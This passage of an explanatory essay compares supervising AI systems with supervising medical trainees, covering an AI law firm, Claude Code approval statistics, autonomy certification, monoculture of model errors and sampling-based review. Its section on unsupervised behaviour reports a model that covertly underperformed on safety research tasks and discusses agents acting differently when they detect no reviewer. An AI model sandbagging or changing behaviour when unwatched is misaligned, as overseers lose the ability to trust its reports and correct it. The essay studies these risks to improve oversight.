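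He may not have needed to sample. According to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, users started more than 600 claims in just over a year, or about a dozen a week. One solicitor could plausibly read that many.

Outsiders have little evidence about the quality of the documents. For a television documentary, Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared court papers for a builder whose customer owed £4,500. The trainee's supervisor, who didn't know which was which, preferred the trainee's because they included more information. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and cost £120. Garfield has won a trial, for a freelancer with £7,000 in unpaid fees, although a human barrister argued the case and the Law Gazette reports that the judgment is unpublished. In these interviews Young doesn't say how often he corrects a document,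 and a regulator would need to know that most before Young stopped reading them all.

Sampling by risk would make sense for this work. Young says that defended claims take the most time to check but make up only 2% to 5% of cases. A solicitor could keep reading every defended claim and check only a sample of the £2 reminders, where a mistake does less harm.

The SRA has since authorised other firms of this kind. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the SRA approved LawFairy, which handles immigration matters entirely through AI. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) reports that LawFairy completed its first consumer case, a UK visa for a Swiss national, that November.

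### Users who stop approving each action

No regulator checks how closely most people supervise the AI agents they use at work. An AI agent is a system that can act through tools, for example by running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. By default, users must approve each action, but they can also let the agent act without asking for approval.

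Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This would resemble a resident's move from direct to indirect supervision. The explanation is reasonable, but the study doesn't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the approval rate among those who remained.

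Approving a single command is a form of ad hoc entrustment, since the user judges one action and sets no precedent. Turning on automatic approval gives a standing permission, but one person grants it in a moment, without a committee or a file of evidence. It also covers kinds of work the user has never seen the agent do, whereas a hospital would grant a resident one activity at a time. This is somewhat easier to justify in programming, because users can withdraw the permission at once and can usually undo a mistake in code. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built by Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

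Users who keep approving each action may not be supervising much either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

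The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than a real programmer. But that doesn't explain why they got worse as the session went on. Their decline looks more like the boredom of a robotaxi's safety driver. Users examine larger decisions more closely, and reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check of each action the default for most individual and small-team users, so a second program now does much of the routine supervision.

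### Levels of autonomy and how an agent moves between them

Several researchers have proposed more deliberate ways to grant autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what the user still does.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time |
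| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off important actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its ability. A developer can make a capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one work alone on a simple task. They propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which state the highest level at which an agent may work. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the body would run its own private tests. A new tool or working environment would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it.

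The tests would measure how much help an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of the pass mark, a person gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. Surgeons answer a similar question about residents, but these tasks come from a benchmark, so someone has again selected the problems in advance. The certificate also has a narrower purpose than an entrustment decision. It shows that an agent will keep asking for approval as its level requires, but not that its work would be safe if it stopped asking.

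Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, set out rules for moving an agent up and down. Their levels apply to one skill at a time, like entrustable professional activities (EPAs). An agent first observes, then produces drafts in isolation, then produces work that a person approves before it takes effect, and finally works alone under monitoring. After the observation stage, each promotion has up to four conditions:

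- reviewers correct a smaller share of the agent's latest batch of work than they did three batches earlier
- that share is also below a fixed limit
- enough of the batch passes an automatic quality score, if a validated one exists
- a person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

The system demotes a skill without a human decision when the correction rate rises above a second limit, or when the work looks too unlike what the agent has handled before. This avoids the "failure to fail" seen in hospitals, because nobody has to tell a trainee the bad news or defend the decision on appeal.

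Suppose an agent answers queries about invoices, and a manager reviews its replies in batches of 50. The manager corrects 12 replies in the first batch, then eight, five and two. If the limit is a 5% correction rate, the fourth batch qualifies at 4%, and the manager may let the agent answer alone. But two corrections in 50 are consistent with a true rate as high as 12%, so the batches are too small for work where mistakes are serious. The first condition, that the correction rate must fall, also means that an agent that needed no corrections from the start could never be promoted.

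Weber and Taneja acknowledge a more serious weakness in that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped reading carefully. If a manager noticed errors only as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, an agent that got 20% of its replies wrong would have a correction rate below 3% and pass. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally inserting known errors to test the reviewer.

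### A thousand copies of one trainee

Careful reviewers who check 1,000 cases handled by one AI system can estimate how often it fails on similar work, but they have still evaluated only one trainee. A company can then install that system in 1,000 offices, where every copy will tend to make the same mistakes.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this with AI agents that answered forecasting questions. The correlation between the errors of two agents running the same model was about 0.68, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. If *n* agents have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth this many independent ones:

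*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For ten agents, that comes to about 1.4. For 1,000 it is only about 1.5, because it can never exceed 1/*r*. In the experiment, ten agents trading in a prediction market were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone (70.2%). An office that has a second copy check the first therefore gets much less than an independent second opinion.

A model from another company may not help much more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It measured how far each forecast was from the outcome, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.68.

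Some of this agreement comes from the questions rather than the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will seem to share errors if both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, even if neither depends on the other. Similarly, a surprising election result would make any group of sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. Residents probably share many errors for similar reasons, so these studies would need a human comparison group to show how much worse the problem is for AI.

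The difference between copies and people still affects how harm spreads. Suppose one trainee lawyer in 100 misunderstands a certain court deadline. If 1,000 firms each hire a trainee, about ten firms will have the problem, and a colleague may well notice it. If all 1,000 firms use one AI system with a 1% chance of the same misunderstanding, probably no firm will have the problem, but there is a 1% chance that all of them will miss the deadline at once. The average number of affected firms is the same, but when every firm relies on the same system, there may be nobody nearby who would have done the work differently.

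Shared judgement can also be unfair to individuals. A job applicant whom one employer's software wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, but that helps little if the other employers use the same software. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can suit each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off than if the organisations had judged independently.

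### Work the reviewers never saw

A supervised record is also evidence only about the kind of work it covers. Young has suggested disputes over housing repairs as a possible next step for Garfield. The system could reuse its handling of small claims procedure, but hundreds of letters about unpaid invoices would show little about whether it can tell a serious damp problem from a minor one. A firm would have good reason to go back to checking everything on the new claims, as a hospital does when a resident takes up a new activity.

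Weber and Taneja's pilot gives a small example of the problem. An AI system gave advice in the style of a particular professional, and another AI model scored its answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities. When the questions moved to new topics, the average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930. But the score for giving a clear and realistic next step was just 0.770, so an office that tracked only the average might have missed this weakness. A different way of generating the answers brought the average back up to 0.957. The pilot used at most 60 questions in each condition and no significance tests, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

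The largest supervised records of AI agents come from programming, which accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents. Programmers can run tests and often see within minutes that the code is wrong, whereas a solicitor may not learn for months that a letter conceded too much. Years of good results in programming would therefore be weak evidence for legal work, even if the same model did both.

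### Behaviour when nobody is checking

Supervised work is a good guide to unsupervised work only if the worker behaves the same way in both. Trainees may take more care when a senior is watching, which is one reason for hospitals to check charts as well.

OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without disclosing it. An office therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of its work, any more than an attending can rely on a resident who isn't truthful. It also can't assume that an agent will work equally well on every task it can do.

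A resident knows when the attending has gone home, but an AI agent can respond to being unsupervised only if something in its instructions or its work reveals that no one is reviewing. A firm can keep the agent from knowing which documents will be checked by choosing them after the agent has finished. It should also avoid relying on test cases with obviously invented clients, since an agent might handle those differently from real ones.

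### Logs, replays and larger samples

An AI system can leave a much fuller record than a trainee does. In *Garfield Law*, a 2025 American Arbitration Association interview, Long says that Garfield logs everything its users do and which route each claim takes. The firm reports on this to the SRA and meets with it quarterly. A surgical resident's log, by contrast, may list 850 operations without showing who made the difficult decisions.

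Engineers can also rerun a system's work. If a solicitor finds that the system miscalculates the deadline when a debtor has made a part payment, the firm can search every earlier claim for part payments, contact the clients affected and run the corrected system on the same files. If a trainee had made that mistake, a partner would have to reopen the files one by one and might never learn why it happened. As with robotaxis, one correction can reach every office that uses the system.

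The samples can also be far larger. Long says his team spends most of its time on testing and runs many simulated claims at once, with an AI model playing the user. These tests can quickly find a wrong step in the procedure. They are less likely to show how real clients go wrong, since Bean's team found that simulated patients did not predict the trouble people had with medical chatbots.

A system can build a record before anyone relies on it. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "silent deployment", in which a clinical AI system runs alongside doctors and records what it would have recommended. The doctors decide without seeing its answers, which avoids automation bias and keeps the system from affecting any patient. A law firm could do the same by having solicitors draft 100 replies to defended claims while the system drafts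 its own, then asking an outside lawyer to compare them blind.

Finally, an AI system that has passed a test can repeat its performance more exactly than a person can. A resident who managed a case well in March may be exhausted when a similar one arrives in June. An AI system doesn't get tired, although a language model can give different answers to the same question unless engineers fix its settings. Even then, the consistency lasts only until the next model update.

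With these advantages, a firm like Garfield could cautiously introduce sampling. A solicitor could read every document of a given type until 300 in a row had needed no legal correction, which by the rule of three would put the error rate for that type at no more than about 1%. Colleagues could plant a few errors to check that the solicitor was still reading carefully. After that, the solicitor could check a random tenth of the routine letters and all defended claims, and go back to reading everything if corrections increased.
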